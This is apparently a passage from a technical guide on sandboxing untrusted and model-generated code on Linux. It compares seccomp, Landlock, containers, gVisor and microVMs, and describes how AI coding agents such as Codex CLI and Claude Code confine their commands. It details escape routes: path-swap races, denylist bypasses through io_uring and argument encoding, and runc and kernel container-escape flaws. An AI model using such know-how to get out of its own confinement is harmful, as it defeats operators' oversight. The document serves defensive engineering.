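The `USER_NOTIF` verdict lets another process make the decision. This supervisor can read the suspended program's memory, so it can read the path, which the filter cannot. But Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions", such as enforcing path rules.

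Telling the kernel to continue the original call is dangerous because the program can change the path after the supervisor checks it. Suppose one thread asks to open `/work/notes.txt`. The supervisor reads that path and approves the call, but after it reads the path, a second thread replaces the text with `/home/ana/keys.txt`. The kernel reads the path only after the supervisor has answered, so it opens Ana's keys.

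The supervisor can avoid this race by copying the path once, opening the file itself and placing the descriptor in the program. This makes the supervisor a trusted helper, with all the problems that brings, and it has to open the file safely. After opening the program's memory, it must also check that the request is still pending, because the program may have died and its process number may have passed to an unrelated process. According to the man page, notification is meant only for a different purpose, such as mounting a file system for a container that lacks the privileges to do so.

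### Allowlists, denylists and new system calls

A system-call filter can list either the calls it permits (an allowlist) or the calls it forbids (a denylist). The Linux man-pages strongly recommend an allowlist, because someone has to update a denylist whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option. A program can also get past a denylist by writing a forbidden value differently. Many calls use only the lower half of a 64-bit argument, but the filter receives all 64 bits. If the program changes the upper half, the value may no longer match the one on the denylist, even though the kernel treats them as equal.

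io_uring, added in Linux 5.1, shows what this means in practice. It lets a program place requests to open files, connect to servers or send data in memory that it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries them out without a separate system call for each, so seccomp never sees them individually. A denylist that forbids `connect` but predates io_uring leaves another way to connect. An allowlist from the same year refuses the call that sets up io_uring, because nobody had put it on the list.

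An allowlist can break harmless programs. After an update, a language runtime may start using a call that the list doesn't include, and a grader may record the resulting failures as wrong answers. Before enforcing the list, an operator can run known-correct programs and use the `LOG` verdict to collect the calls they make.

A system-call filter can still give different results on different machines. On many machines, a program reads the clock through a small library that the kernel places in the program's memory, without making a system call. On a machine with a different clock source, the same program makes a system call to read the clock, and a filter tested only on the first kind of machine may block it.

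Even a good allowlist of system calls doesn't settle most questions about file access. According to the Linux kernel documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for building one.

### Landlock

Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation of the facility, describes how a process can restrict itself in four steps:

1. It creates a ruleset, which lists the kinds of access that the kernel should refuse by default. Anything missing from this list stays unrestricted.
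2. It opens each directory that the code will need and adds a rule granting rights to everything beneath it. A rule can also cover a single file.
3. It sets `no_new_privs`.
4. It enforces the ruleset on itself.

The last step is irreversible. Every process that the code starts inherits the restrictions and can add rulesets but not remove them. Each ruleset forms a layer, up to 16, and the kernel allows an access only if every layer allows it. Ordinary file permissions still apply.

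The following part of a launcher lets a program read and execute files in `/usr` and read and write in `/work`. It omits error handling and uses Salaün's function names for the system calls.

```c
void allow(int rules, const char *path, __u64 rights) {
    struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
        .allowed_access = rights,
        .parent_fd = open(path, O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC),
    };
    landlock_add_rule(rules, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0);
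    close(rule.parent_fd);
}

__u64 read_rights =
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_EXECUTE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_FILE |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_READ_DIR;
__u64 write_rights =
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_WRITE_FILE | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_REG | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_DIR |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_SYM | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_FILE |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REMOVE_DIR | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER;
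__u64 never_granted =
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_CHAR | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_BLOCK |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_SOCK | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_MAKE_FIFO |
    LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_IOCTL_DEV | LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_RESOLVE_UNIX;

struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs = read_rights | write_rights | never_granted,
};
int rules = landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0);
allow(rules, "/usr", read_rights);
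allow(rules, "/work", read_rights | write_rights);

prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0);
landlock_restrict_self(rules, 0);
```

`TRUNCATE` is the right to shorten or empty a file. It is separate from the right to write, and a program can empty a file it has opened only for reading, so a ruleset should always list both. `REFER` is the right to move or link files between directories. Real programs usually need a few more rules, such as those for `/dev/null` and some files in `/etc`.

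Suppose the code runs under Ana's user ID, and `/work/out` is a symbolic link to `/home/ana`:

| What the code tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads a library in `/usr` | Allowed |
| Changes a file in `/usr` | Refused |
| Writes `/work/notes.txt` | Allowed |
| Reads `/work/../home/ana/keys.txt` | Refused |
| Reads `/work/out/keys.txt` through the link | Refused |
| Swaps a directory for a link while the kernel resolves a path | Refused if the path ends outside |
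| Makes a hard link in `/work` to `/home/ana/keys.txt` | Refused |
| Connects to Docker's socket | Refused |
| Asks for the size and date of `/home/ana/keys.txt` | Allowed |

The kernel applies the rules after it has found the file. It looks for rules on that file and on each directory above it. The path `/work/out/keys.txt` leads to a file in `/home/ana`, and no directory from there up to the root has a rule, so the kernel denies access. The decision doesn't depend on how the path is written, so the code can't use `..`, unusual spellings or symbolic links to get around the rules. The check is also part of opening the file, so the code can't change what the path leads to between the two.

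The code also can't gain rights by moving or linking a file, because the kernel refuses any move or link that would give it more access to that file. But as with `openat2`, existing hard links and mounts in `/work` can still give access to outside files.

These rules bind only the code and its descendants, so trusted helpers still have to open files safely.

### What Landlock covers

Landlock first appeared in Linux 5.13 and has expanded since. A program can ask the kernel for its version of the interface:

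| Interface version | What it added |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | Moving and linking files between directories |
| 3 | Truncating files |
| 4 | TCP connections and listening, by port number |
| 5 | Device-specific commands |
| 6 | Signals and abstract Unix sockets |
| 9 | Unix sockets that have a path |
| 10 | UDP, by port number |
| 12 | Use of capabilities and namespaces |

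Versions 7, 8 and 11 changed logging and how a process applies the rules. A kernel in use today may be well behind the newest version. Salaün's documentation for Linux 7.2, dated June 2026, stops at version 10. Salaün's documentation for Linux 6.15 shows that Landlock covered TCP, signals and abstract sockets in that release, but not UDP or sockets with a path, so it would not have stopped code from connecting to Docker.

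The example above needs version 9, and an older kernel rejects its ruleset. Salaün recommends leaving out whatever the kernel doesn't support, so that users get as much protection as possible. That is sensible for a program guarding against its own bugs, but a harness for untrusted code should refuse to start if any essential restriction is missing.

**Metadata** is the largest gap in the file rules. Landlock currently can't restrict the calls that report a file's size and dates or change its owner, permissions or timestamps. In the example, code that runs as Ana can't read her keys, but it can make the key file readable to every other account on the machine. A seccomp filter can refuse the calls that change permissions, but then the code can't make its own scripts in `/work` executable. Running the code under a separate user ID avoids the problem, because the kernel doesn't let one ordinary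 user change the permissions on another's files.

**Network rules** restrict connections by port but not by address, so code that may connect to port 443 may do so on any server. The TCP rules also don't cover related protocols such as SCTP and Multipath TCP. If the code needs no network, it's simpler to block internet sockets with seccomp, as long as the filter also blocks io_uring.

A Landlock ruleset can separately prevent the code from signalling processes outside its own restrictions, but it can't make exceptions for particular processes. Landlock always restricts debugging of other processes, with no rule needed. This also keeps the code from reading the harness's starting environment in `/proc`, even if both run under the same user ID.

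**Descriptors opened before Landlock takes effect** keep the access they had, so Landlock doesn't protect hidden tests that the launcher has left open. An inherited directory descriptor lets the code list that directory, but the kernel still checks any attempt to open a file inside it. Landlock's restriction on device commands also doesn't apply to a terminal inherited as standard input. On older systems, a program could control other processes through such a terminal if they shared it, so the harness should connect standard input to something else, as the earlier launcher does.

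Before version 8, a ruleset applied only to the thread that enforced it and any children that thread created afterwards, so other threads already running stayed unrestricted. A single-threaded launcher avoids this.

### Combining the two

A launcher should apply Landlock before seccomp, because a strict seccomp filter would block the calls that set up Landlock. The launcher can set the resource limits, close unneeded descriptors, set `no_new_privs`, enforce the Landlock ruleset, install the seccomp filter and call exec, in that order. Landlock then restricts which files the code can use, and seccomp limits how much of the kernel it can reach by blocking system calls it doesn't need.

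The overhead depends on how often the code calls the kernel. Seccomp slows system calls, and each additional filter slows them further, though recent kernels cache which calls a filter always allows and skip running it for those. Landlock adds work when a program opens, creates or moves a file, but not at each later read or write. A large build that opens hundreds of thousands of files is therefore a better test of the overhead than a short calculation.

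### What coding agents use

OpenAI's Codex CLI used this pair on Linux at first. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) describes Landlock rules that limited writing to approved directories and a seccomp filter that blocked the network. Codex now uses bubblewrap by default, which builds a private view of the file system out of namespaces, but still sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp filter for the network. According to OpenAI, Landlock remains as a legacy option that users can switch on.

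Within a Landlock ruleset, a rule that grants access to a directory also covers everything below it, and no other rule can take that access away. If `/work` is writable, a rule for `/work/.git` can't make that directory read-only. Coding agents need it to be read-only to protect Git settings and hooks from the code they run. Bubblewrap can do this by mounting `/work/.git` read-only inside the writable directory.

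Codex looks for bubblewrap installed on the machine, but OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* excludes any copy in the current working directory. Otherwise a malicious repository could supply its own version of the program that is supposed to confine it.

Claude Code also uses bubblewrap on Linux, and a relay passes network traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic offers an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets. Users who leave it out should check whether commands can reach Docker or an SSH agent. Under WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, blocking these sockets also stops sandboxed commands from starting Windows programs because, according to Anthropic, WSL passes such requests through a Unix socket.

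The restrictions cover the shell commands that Claude runs and every process those commands start. They don't cover Claude Code's built-in tools, hooks or MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools). Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in its sandbox runtime or a container to put everything behind one boundary. This would also have contained the flaw described earlier, in which Claude Code's own process followed a link that a sandboxed command had created.

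Google's Gemini CLI can run inside a Docker or Podman container on Linux, so it relies on the container's restrictions.

On macOS, all three agents use Seatbelt, the operating system's built-in sandbox. An agent starts a command through `sandbox-exec` with a profile, a text that lists what the command may do. Part of a profile might read:

```
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/usr"))
(allow file-read* file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/work"))
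(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/work/.git"))
```

The kernel applies the profile to the command and its descendants. Unlike Landlock, Seatbelt lets a later rule deny part of what an earlier rule allowed, so the last line makes `.git` read-only. The profile also controls access to the network and other system services. Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` years ago, but it still works, and agents still depend on it.

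Windows has no ready equivalent of Seatbelt, seccomp or bubblewrap, according to OpenAI, which built a separate Windows sandbox for Codex.

### Bugs in the kernel

Seccomp and Landlock are enforced by the same kernel that the untrusted code calls. If a permitted call reaches a bug that lets the code change the kernel's memory, the code can remove or ignore its restrictions. A program can do little useful work without `openat` and `write`, but a filter that permits them exposes much of the kernel's file-system code.

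Landlock had a flaw that let a program gain extra access by moving or linking files in some arrangements of mounted directories. Salaün lists this among the errors that kernel developers have since fixed.

Seccomp reduces the kernel's exposure by blocking system calls, and blocking the creation of user namespaces reduces it considerably further. An unprivileged process can normally create a user namespace and hold every capability inside it, which exposes kernel code that ordinary programs never reach. `no_new_privs` doesn't prevent this, but a seccomp filter or version 12 of Landlock can.

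Anthropic uses more than process restrictions in some of its products. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Willison summarises the company's account: Claude Code uses bubblewrap or Seatbelt when it runs on a user's machine, Claude.ai uses gVisor, and Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine.

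## What does a container add, and what does it still share with the host?

A container leaves forbidden files out of the directory tree that the code can see, so it doesn't need to recognise every way of requesting them, as a path check does. If the code tries to open `/home/ana/keys.txt`, the kernel looks in the container's tree and returns the ordinary "no such file" error. A symbolic link to `/home/ana` fails in the same way, because the kernel resolves it in that tree too.

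A container consists of ordinary processes running on the host's kernel, confined by namespaces, reduced privileges and usually a control group. The container runtime, a trusted program, sets this up before the untrusted code starts.

### What the namespaces hide

A namespace gives a process its own version of something that processes normally share.

| Namespace | What the container has of its own | Effect on untrusted code |
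|---|---|---|
| Mount | The list of mounted file systems | Files that the runtime did not mount are missing |
| Process | Process numbers | It can't see, signal or debug outside processes |
| Network | Network devices, addresses and ports | Without a connected device, it can't reach any other machine |
| IPC | Shared memory and message queues | It can't use them to pass data to outside programs |
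| User | User IDs, group IDs and privileges | Root in the container can be an ordinary user on the host |

The first process in a process namespace has process ID 1. When it exits, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace, including any that have started their own sessions. The container runtime has to mount a new `/proc`, because the host's `/proc` would list the host's processes.

According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have different user IDs and privileges inside a user namespace than outside, where it can be an ordinary, unprivileged user. For example, it might be user 0 (root) in the container and user 100000 on the host. It can then mount file systems in its own mount namespace, but if it escapes, it has only the rights of user 100000 on the host. Docker doesn't use a user namespace by default, so root in an ordinary Docker container has the same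 user ID as root on the host.

### Changing the root directory

The older way to hide files is `chroot`, which changes the directory from which a process resolves absolute paths. Linux man-pages' *chroot(2)* warns that the call does nothing else and is not intended for security. The rest of the host's tree stays mounted, and the process can still reach it through a directory it already has open. If someone moves the process's working directory out of the new root, the process can use `..` to climb from there into the host's tree. A process that keeps root's privileges can also escape without outside help.

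Container runtimes use `pivot_root` in a new mount namespace instead. It changes which file system is mounted at the root, so the runtime can then unmount the old one. Setting up a container's files takes these steps:

1. The runtime starts a child in a new mount namespace, which begins with a copy of the host's mounts.
2. The child marks those mounts as private, so that its changes don't spread to the host.
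3. It assembles the new tree in a directory, for example with `/usr` mounted read-only and one writable directory for the code.
4. It calls `pivot_root`, which makes that directory the root and moves the old root to a place beneath it.
5. It unmounts the old root and moves to the new `/`.

According to the Linux man page *pivot_root(2)*, the call also moves other processes in the namespace off the old root if it was their root or working directory. The call does not close file descriptors, so the runtime must close any that lead to the host's files.

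### Dropping capabilities

Linux divides root's authority into about 40 capabilities. For example, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE lets a process ignore file permissions, and CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it debug other users' processes. The runtime needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN to mount file systems and call `pivot_root`, but the untrusted code doesn't. If the code kept that capability, it could change the mounts again.

The runtime therefore drops capabilities before it calls exec. It should also remove them from the bounding set, which limits the capabilities a process can gain by running a program. Otherwise the process could regain them by running a setuid-root program, which runs as root no matter who starts it.

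### The same program before and after

This program prints some of what it can see:

```python
import os, socket

print(os.getuid())
print(os.listdir("/home"))
print(sum(name.isdigit() for name in os.listdir("/proc")))
print([name for _, name in socket.if_nameindex()])
print(os.uname().release)
```

On a typical machine the output might change as follows:

| What it prints | As a plain subprocess | In a container without a network |
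|---|---|---|
| User ID | 1000 | 10001 |
| Directories in `/home` | `ana` | None |
| Number of processes | 312 | 1 |
| Network devices | `lo`, `eth0` | `lo` |
| Kernel release | 6.12.9 | 6.12.9 |

The device `lo` is the loopback, which connects the container only to itself. The kernel release stays the same because both runs use the same kernel.

### isolate, a contest sandbox

In *A New Contest Sandbox*, Mareš and Blackham (2012) applied this design to programming contests. Most contest sandboxes at the time used `ptrace`, the system call that debuggers rely on. The kernel stopped the contestant's program before each system call, and a monitoring process examined the arguments and either allowed the call or killed the program.

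This design was abandoned for three reasons. A `ptrace` sandbox couldn't reliably confine programs with several threads, which was a problem for languages such as Java. The list of permitted system calls depended on the processor architecture, and 32-bit programs on 64-bit machines complicated it further. Stopping the program at every system call also took time.

To measure this cost, they ran a program that made 1,000,000 system calls, 50 times under each arrangement:

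| Sandbox | Average time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 seconds | – |
| `ptrace` | 9.26 seconds | 160% |
| Namespaces | 3.56 seconds | 0% |

The `ptrace` sandbox added five to six microseconds per system call. Most contest programs make at most about 10,000 calls, so this would slow them by only about 0.06 seconds. The delay mattered for interactive tasks, in which a program exchanges many short messages with the grader. Namespaces added no measurable delay because the kernel looks up files and processes the same way whether or not a program is in a container. The test covered system calls on one 2012 machine and did not compare the sandboxes' setup times.

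isolate is now a separate project. According to ucw.cz, several contest systems use it, most prominently CMS. A run with 5 seconds of CPU time, 10 seconds of wall time and 512 MiB of memory looks like this:

```sh
dir=$(isolate --cg --box-id=3 --init)
cp answer.py input.txt "$dir/box/"
isolate --cg --box-id=3 --time=5 --wall-time=10 --cg-mem=524288 \
        --stdin=input.txt --stdout=output.txt --meta=run3.txt \
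        --run -- /usr/bin/python3 answer.py
cp "$dir/box/output.txt" results/
isolate --cg --box-id=3 --cleanup
```

`--init` creates an empty working directory, which appears to the program as `/box`. `--run` builds the namespaces, switches to an unprivileged user ID reserved for box 3 and starts the program. By default the program can write to `/box`, `/tmp` and a shared-memory directory, and can read system directories such as `/usr` and `/lib`. It receives almost no environment variables and inherits no file descriptors beyond the standard three. Unlike RLIMIT_CPU, `--time` accepts fractions of a second. The file `run3.txt` records the time and memory used and a status code, such as `TO` for a timeout.

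By default, isolate also removes everything the program created except regular files and directories, so the grader's `cp` can't follow a symbolic link that the program left at `output.txt`. The `--cleanup` option deletes the working directory.

In general, isolate restricts which objects a program can reach rather than which system calls it can make. For example, a program may create a network socket but has nowhere to connect it. *ISOLATE(1)* lists some exceptions, which are needed because the kernel doesn't give every kind of object a namespace. One is the keyring, a kernel store for cryptographic keys, which a contestant's program could use to save one test's input for the next run. Two simultaneous runs could also signal to each other by locking a shared system file, even a read-only one. isolate therefore blocks the system calls for keyrings, file locks and sockets between virtual machines,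 as well as all of io_uring.

Mareš and Blackham anticipated this weakness in 2012, warning that a new kernel might add objects outside the known namespaces, but they expected new namespaces to come with them. The list of blocked calls shows that namespaces alone still aren't enough.

### A container for model-generated code

Docker's default settings suit trusted services better than untrusted code. They give the container a network connection, a writable root file system and no memory cap. This command sets stricter limits:

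```sh
docker run --rm --name run42 \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /scratch:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=64m,nr_inodes=1000 \
  --workdir /scratch \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/runs/42,dst=/task,readonly \
  --network none \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --pids-limit 64 \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m \
  --cpus 1 \
  --log-driver none \
  "$image" python3 /task/answer.py
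```

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `--user` | Runs the code as an ordinary user, so file permissions still protect root's files if it escapes |
| `--read-only` | Stops the code from changing installed programs and libraries |
| `--tmpfs` | Provides scratch space with at most 64 MiB and 1,000 files, which disappears after the run |
| `--mount` | Shows the code its task and nothing else from the host, and prevents changes to it |
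| `--network none` | Leaves only the loopback device |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes all of root's separate powers, including from the bounding set |
| `no-new-privileges` | Stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining privileges |
| `--pids-limit`, `--memory`, `--cpus` | Set the control group's caps on processes, memory and CPU rate |
| `--memory-swap` | Prevents swapping, because Docker counts memory and swap together here |
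| `--log-driver none` | Keeps Docker from saving the program's output to the host's disk |

Docker also applies its default seccomp profile unless the operator turns it off. Even with `--read-only`, the code can write to `/dev/shm`, a shared-memory directory of 64 MiB by default, but whatever it stores there counts toward the memory cap. The `noexec` option stops the code from running a program it has compiled in `/scratch`, so a C exercise would need `exec` instead.

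The command sets no deadline. If the harness kills the `docker run` process after 10 seconds, the container can keep running, because Docker's background service started it. The harness should call `docker kill run42` instead. It also has to cap the output it reads.

Podala Narasimha gives a similar configuration for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. It limits the container to one CPU core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. It identifies the container image by a hash of its contents, so nobody can substitute another image under the same name, and withholds the access token that Kubernetes normally places in each container. It runs the container under gVisor because the other settings don't protect against a flaw in the host's kernel.

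### The shared kernel

Two kernel flaws in spring 2026 demonstrated this limit. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes the first, CVE-2026-31431, which dates from Linux 4.14 in 2017. It let an unprivileged user change four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy (the page cache) of any file they could read, and use this to become root. A read-only mount didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only needed to read the file.

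All containers on a host share its page cache. According to InfoQ (2026), a change made from one container therefore affected all the others, and namespaces blocked neither Copy Fail nor the next flaw, Dirty Frag. Dirty Frag became public less than two weeks after Copy Fail and also let an ordinary user become root (Tok, 2026, *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*). Operators have to update the host's kernel to fix such flaws, because updating the container image doesn't change the kernel.

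### The runtime that prepares the container

A runtime that handles an untrusted image as root is a trusted helper. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three high-severity flaws in runc that followed from this. In each, runc wrote to or mounted a file without making sure it was the intended one.

| Flaw | What runc was doing | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | Hiding sensitive files in `/proc` by mounting `/dev/null` over them | An attacker could replace `/dev/null` with a link, and runc then made the link's target writable |
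| CVE-2025-52565 | Connecting the container's console to a terminal | runc followed a link in place of the terminal |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Writing security labels and kernel settings in `/proc` | An attacker could redirect the write to another file in `/proc` |

Some files in `/proc` control the whole host, so writing to them can crash it or let code escape. In the third flaw, runc checked that the labels went to a file in `/proc`, but not that it was the right file. Its developers had added the check after a similar flaw in 2019.

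An attacker could exploit the flaws only through a container with specially arranged mounts, which a malicious image or Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image) could supply. A grader that runs every answer in its own fixed image was therefore much less exposed than a coding agent that builds images from unfamiliar repositories. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) warns that an escape on Kubernetes could give the attacker control of every other container on the machine.

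The developers fixed the flaws in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 with more than 20 patches, including major changes to how runc looks up paths. They also audited all of runc's writes and found no others that an attacker could misuse. The safer lookups at first caused up to about 3% of operations to fail under deliberately extreme load, because runc gave up if `openat2` still reported a possible race after 32 attempts. After the developers allowed more attempts, Sarai saw no failures in over 50,000 tests.

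He calls these errors "very easy-to-make logic flaws". The runtimes crun and youki had similar flaws. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N6TD9MF6* records that one of the company's unreleased models found the later `/dev` flaw in runc, CVE-2026-41579, in April 2026, two months before the fix. Anthropic rated its severity high, assuming it could delete a device file that terminals on the host need. Sarai rated it low because runc stops with an error before it reaches that file.

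The theoretical severity of such flaws is a poor guide to how often attackers use them. After a runc flaw in 2024, LWN observed that nobody had reported widespread exploitation of container vulnerabilities, but could not tell whether good defences or the difficulty of the attacks explained this.

### The dispute over user namespaces

User namespaces limit the harm from flaws in the runtime. For the first two runc flaws, Sarai recommends a user namespace that excludes the host's root user, because root in the container then lacks permission to write to the host's files in `/proc`. For the third, he recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has reduced privileges. AppArmor and SELinux, which add access rules set by an administrator, could not stop the redirected writes. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without a user namespace fundamentally insecure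 and don't treat escapes from them as vulnerabilities.

Since Linux 3.8, released in February 2013, an unprivileged user can create a user namespace (Kerrisk, 2023, *User Namespaces*). Inside it, the user can create the other types of namespace. Bubblewrap and rootless containers depend on this. Without it, they would need a helper that runs as root, as isolate does, and a bug in that helper could give an attacker control of the machine.

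The objection to user namespaces is that they expose extra kernel code. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a Google report in which 44% of the exploits required unprivileged user namespaces, so more than half worked without them. Researchers had submitted those exploits to a bounty programme, so the figure doesn't measure how many real attacks require user namespaces.

iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?* repeats an estimate that user namespaces expose over 200% more of the kernel to a container. The estimate comes from Edera, which sells isolation based on virtual machines, and the post doesn't explain how Edera reached it. The post's main argument doesn't depend on the number. User namespaces reduce the damage from configuration mistakes and runtime flaws, but an attacker who exploits the kernel usually becomes root on the host, whatever user ID the container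 had.

As a compromise, Ubuntu allows only programs whose AppArmor profile permits it to make full use of unprivileged user namespaces. It introduced this restriction in version 23.10 and turned it on by default in 24.04. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* describes the restriction as a way to expose less of the kernel and says it doesn't stop kernel exploits directly.

For a harness, much of the conflict disappears once the sandbox is set up, because the runtime needs a user namespace to build the container but the untrusted code rarely needs to create another. The runtime can drop its capabilities inside the namespace before exec and use seccomp to block the creation of new user namespaces. Docker's default profile already blocks this for code without CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and bubblewrap has an option to block it too. The host still has to let the runtime create the first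 namespace, but a rule like Ubuntu's can allow this for the runtime without allowing it for every program.

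## What do a user-space kernel and a virtual machine add, and at what cost?

Code in a container calls the host's kernel directly. A user-space kernel and a virtual machine each put a second kernel between the code and the host. Code that takes over the second kernel still has to get through that kernel's narrower interface to the host.

A user-space kernel is an ordinary process on the host that handles the untrusted code's system calls itself. The main example is Google's gVisor. A virtual machine runs a guest system with its own Linux kernel, and processor features isolate it from the host.

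### How gVisor opens a file

gVisor has two main parts. The Sentry is the user-space kernel, a new implementation in Go of Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems and networking. The Gofer is a companion process with slightly more privilege, which handles files on the host. According to a post by gVisor (2019), both may make only filtered system calls to the host.

Suppose the operator has shared the host directory `/srv/runs/42` with a sandbox as `/task`, and the code opens `/task/notes.txt`:

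1. The code makes an ordinary `openat` call, and gVisor intercepts it before the host's kernel carries it out. By default gVisor uses seccomp for this, with a filter that hands calls over to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry reads the path from the code's memory and looks it up in the sandbox's own directory tree.
3. The file is on the host, so the Sentry asks the Gofer for it over a socket that connects the two.
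4. The Gofer opens the file and sends back a file descriptor.
5. The Sentry records the descriptor in its own table and gives the code a number that is valid only inside the sandbox.

When the code reads the file, the Sentry reads from the host's descriptor and passes the data to the code. The host's kernel never acts on the path in the code's memory, so the code gains nothing by changing that path after step 2.

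Going through the Gofer takes time, so gVisor (2023) introduced directfs, which lets the Sentry open files in the container's file system directly. Directfs is now on by default, so the Sentry may call `openat` on the host, under severe restrictions. Dangerzone (2024), which converts suspicious documents into safe ones, turned directfs off because it didn't need the speed. It had to turn directfs back on for three weeks because turning it off had caused problems on Tails, a privacy-focused Linux system.

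gVisor's *Security Model* lists the host calls that remain:

| The Sentry may | The Sentry may not |
|---|---|
| Read and write descriptors that it already holds | Open files, unless directfs is on |
| Duplicate and close descriptors | Create sockets, unless the operator chooses host networking |
| Use timers, signals and calls that coordinate threads | Start other programs |
| Exchange packets with a virtual network device | |

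The Sentry handles many requests without a host call. For example, when the code requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own process table. The processes in that table don't appear in the host's process list.

gVisor's introduction for security researchers argues that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. Go also prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in kernels written in C. The argument comes from gVisor's own developers, but it follows from the design. To use a bug in the host's kernel, hostile code normally has to take over the Sentry first, and then the bug has to be within reach of the calls in the left-hand column.

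gVisor is less compatible with existing programs than the host kernel is. The Sentry passes no system call through to the host, so a program can't use a kernel feature that the Sentry doesn't implement, and gVisor deliberately omits many specialised device commands and file-system features.

With gVisor installed as a Docker runtime, the earlier `docker run` command needs only one more option, `--runtime=runsc`. To confirm that it worked, an operator can run `dmesg` in the container. This command normally prints the kernel's log, but the Sentry returns an invented log with lines such as "Digging up root...". For a quick trial, an operator can also use `runsc do`, but by default it lets the code read the host's entire file system.

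### How a virtual machine separates two kernels

Processors with hardware virtualisation have a mode in which a guest's kernel and programs run directly on the processor. A second layer of address translation, which the host controls, confines them to the memory the host has assigned. When the guest does something that needs the host, such as using a device, the processor suspends the guest and returns control to the host. This is called a VM exit.

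Two pieces of software on the host handle exits. The hypervisor (on Linux, a part of the kernel called KVM) switches the processor between host and guest. The virtual machine monitor, usually an ordinary process, imitates the devices the guest expects, such as a disk and a network card.

If the code opens `notes.txt` on the guest's virtual disk, the guest's kernel handles the whole call. When it needs data that it hasn't cached, it requests blocks from the virtual disk, and the monitor reads them from a disk image, one large file on the host. The host's kernel receives the monitor's request to read part of that file, but never the path `notes.txt`.

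Code that becomes root in the guest can modify the guest's kernel in any way without affecting the host. But it can also send any request to the virtual devices, including malformed ones. If the monitor mishandles a request, the attacker may be able to run code in the monitor's process, with that process's rights on the host. The host kernel's virtualisation code is also exposed to attack.

gVisor's developers call virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", but also warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safe. Some of the device code that hosts run for their guests is more complex than a simple system call, and many monitors run without a sandbox of their own.

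### Firecracker and Kata Containers

Firecracker, the monitor Amazon built to run its customers' short functions and containers, exposes less to the guest than a general-purpose monitor does. Agache, Brooker and colleagues described it at the NSDI conference in 2020. They compared it with QEMU, which can emulate a wide range of hardware and has more than 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, written in the memory-safe language Rust. It emulates little more than a network card, a disk, a serial console and enough of a keyboard controller to reset the machine. A virtual machine with so few emulated devices is called a microVM.

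Amazon also assumes that Firecracker may have bugs, so a small launcher puts each monitor in its own namespaces with an unprivileged user ID, a restricted root directory and a seccomp filter. An attacker who takes over the monitor is then still in a tight sandbox on the host. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that the hosted sandbox services E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use Firecracker microVMs for AI agents.

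Kata Containers lets operators keep their container tools and images but runs the containers inside virtual machines. On Kubernetes, it starts a lightweight virtual machine for each pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes schedules together. The containers in a pod share that virtual machine's kernel, so untrusted jobs from different users belong in different pods. Podala Narasimha explains that operators can choose gVisor or Kata for a pod through a Kubernetes setting called RuntimeClass.

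### What the second kernel costs

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) has the best-known gVisor measurements. Agache and colleagues published Firecracker's figures a year later. Both sets are now old, and the 2026 works add very little to them. Podala Narasimha recommends both gVisor and Kata but reports no overhead measurements for either, and Prasakis tests features rather than speed.

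| Cost | System | Result | Source and date | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start time | Firecracker | Under 125 milliseconds until application code runs | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Minimal Linux guest kernel |
| Starts per host | Firecracker | Up to 150 a second | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | One host, many microVMs |
| Memory per instance | Firecracker | About 3 MB on top of the guest's memory | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | 48-core Amazon server |
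| Memory per instance | QEMU | About 131 MB on top of the guest's memory | Agache and colleagues, 2020 | Same server |
| Computation | gVisor | No figure, but the code uses the processor directly | gVisor, undated | Description of the design |
| File-heavy work | gVisor | Opening and closing a file took 216 times as long | Young and colleagues, 2019 | File outside the sandbox, before directfs |
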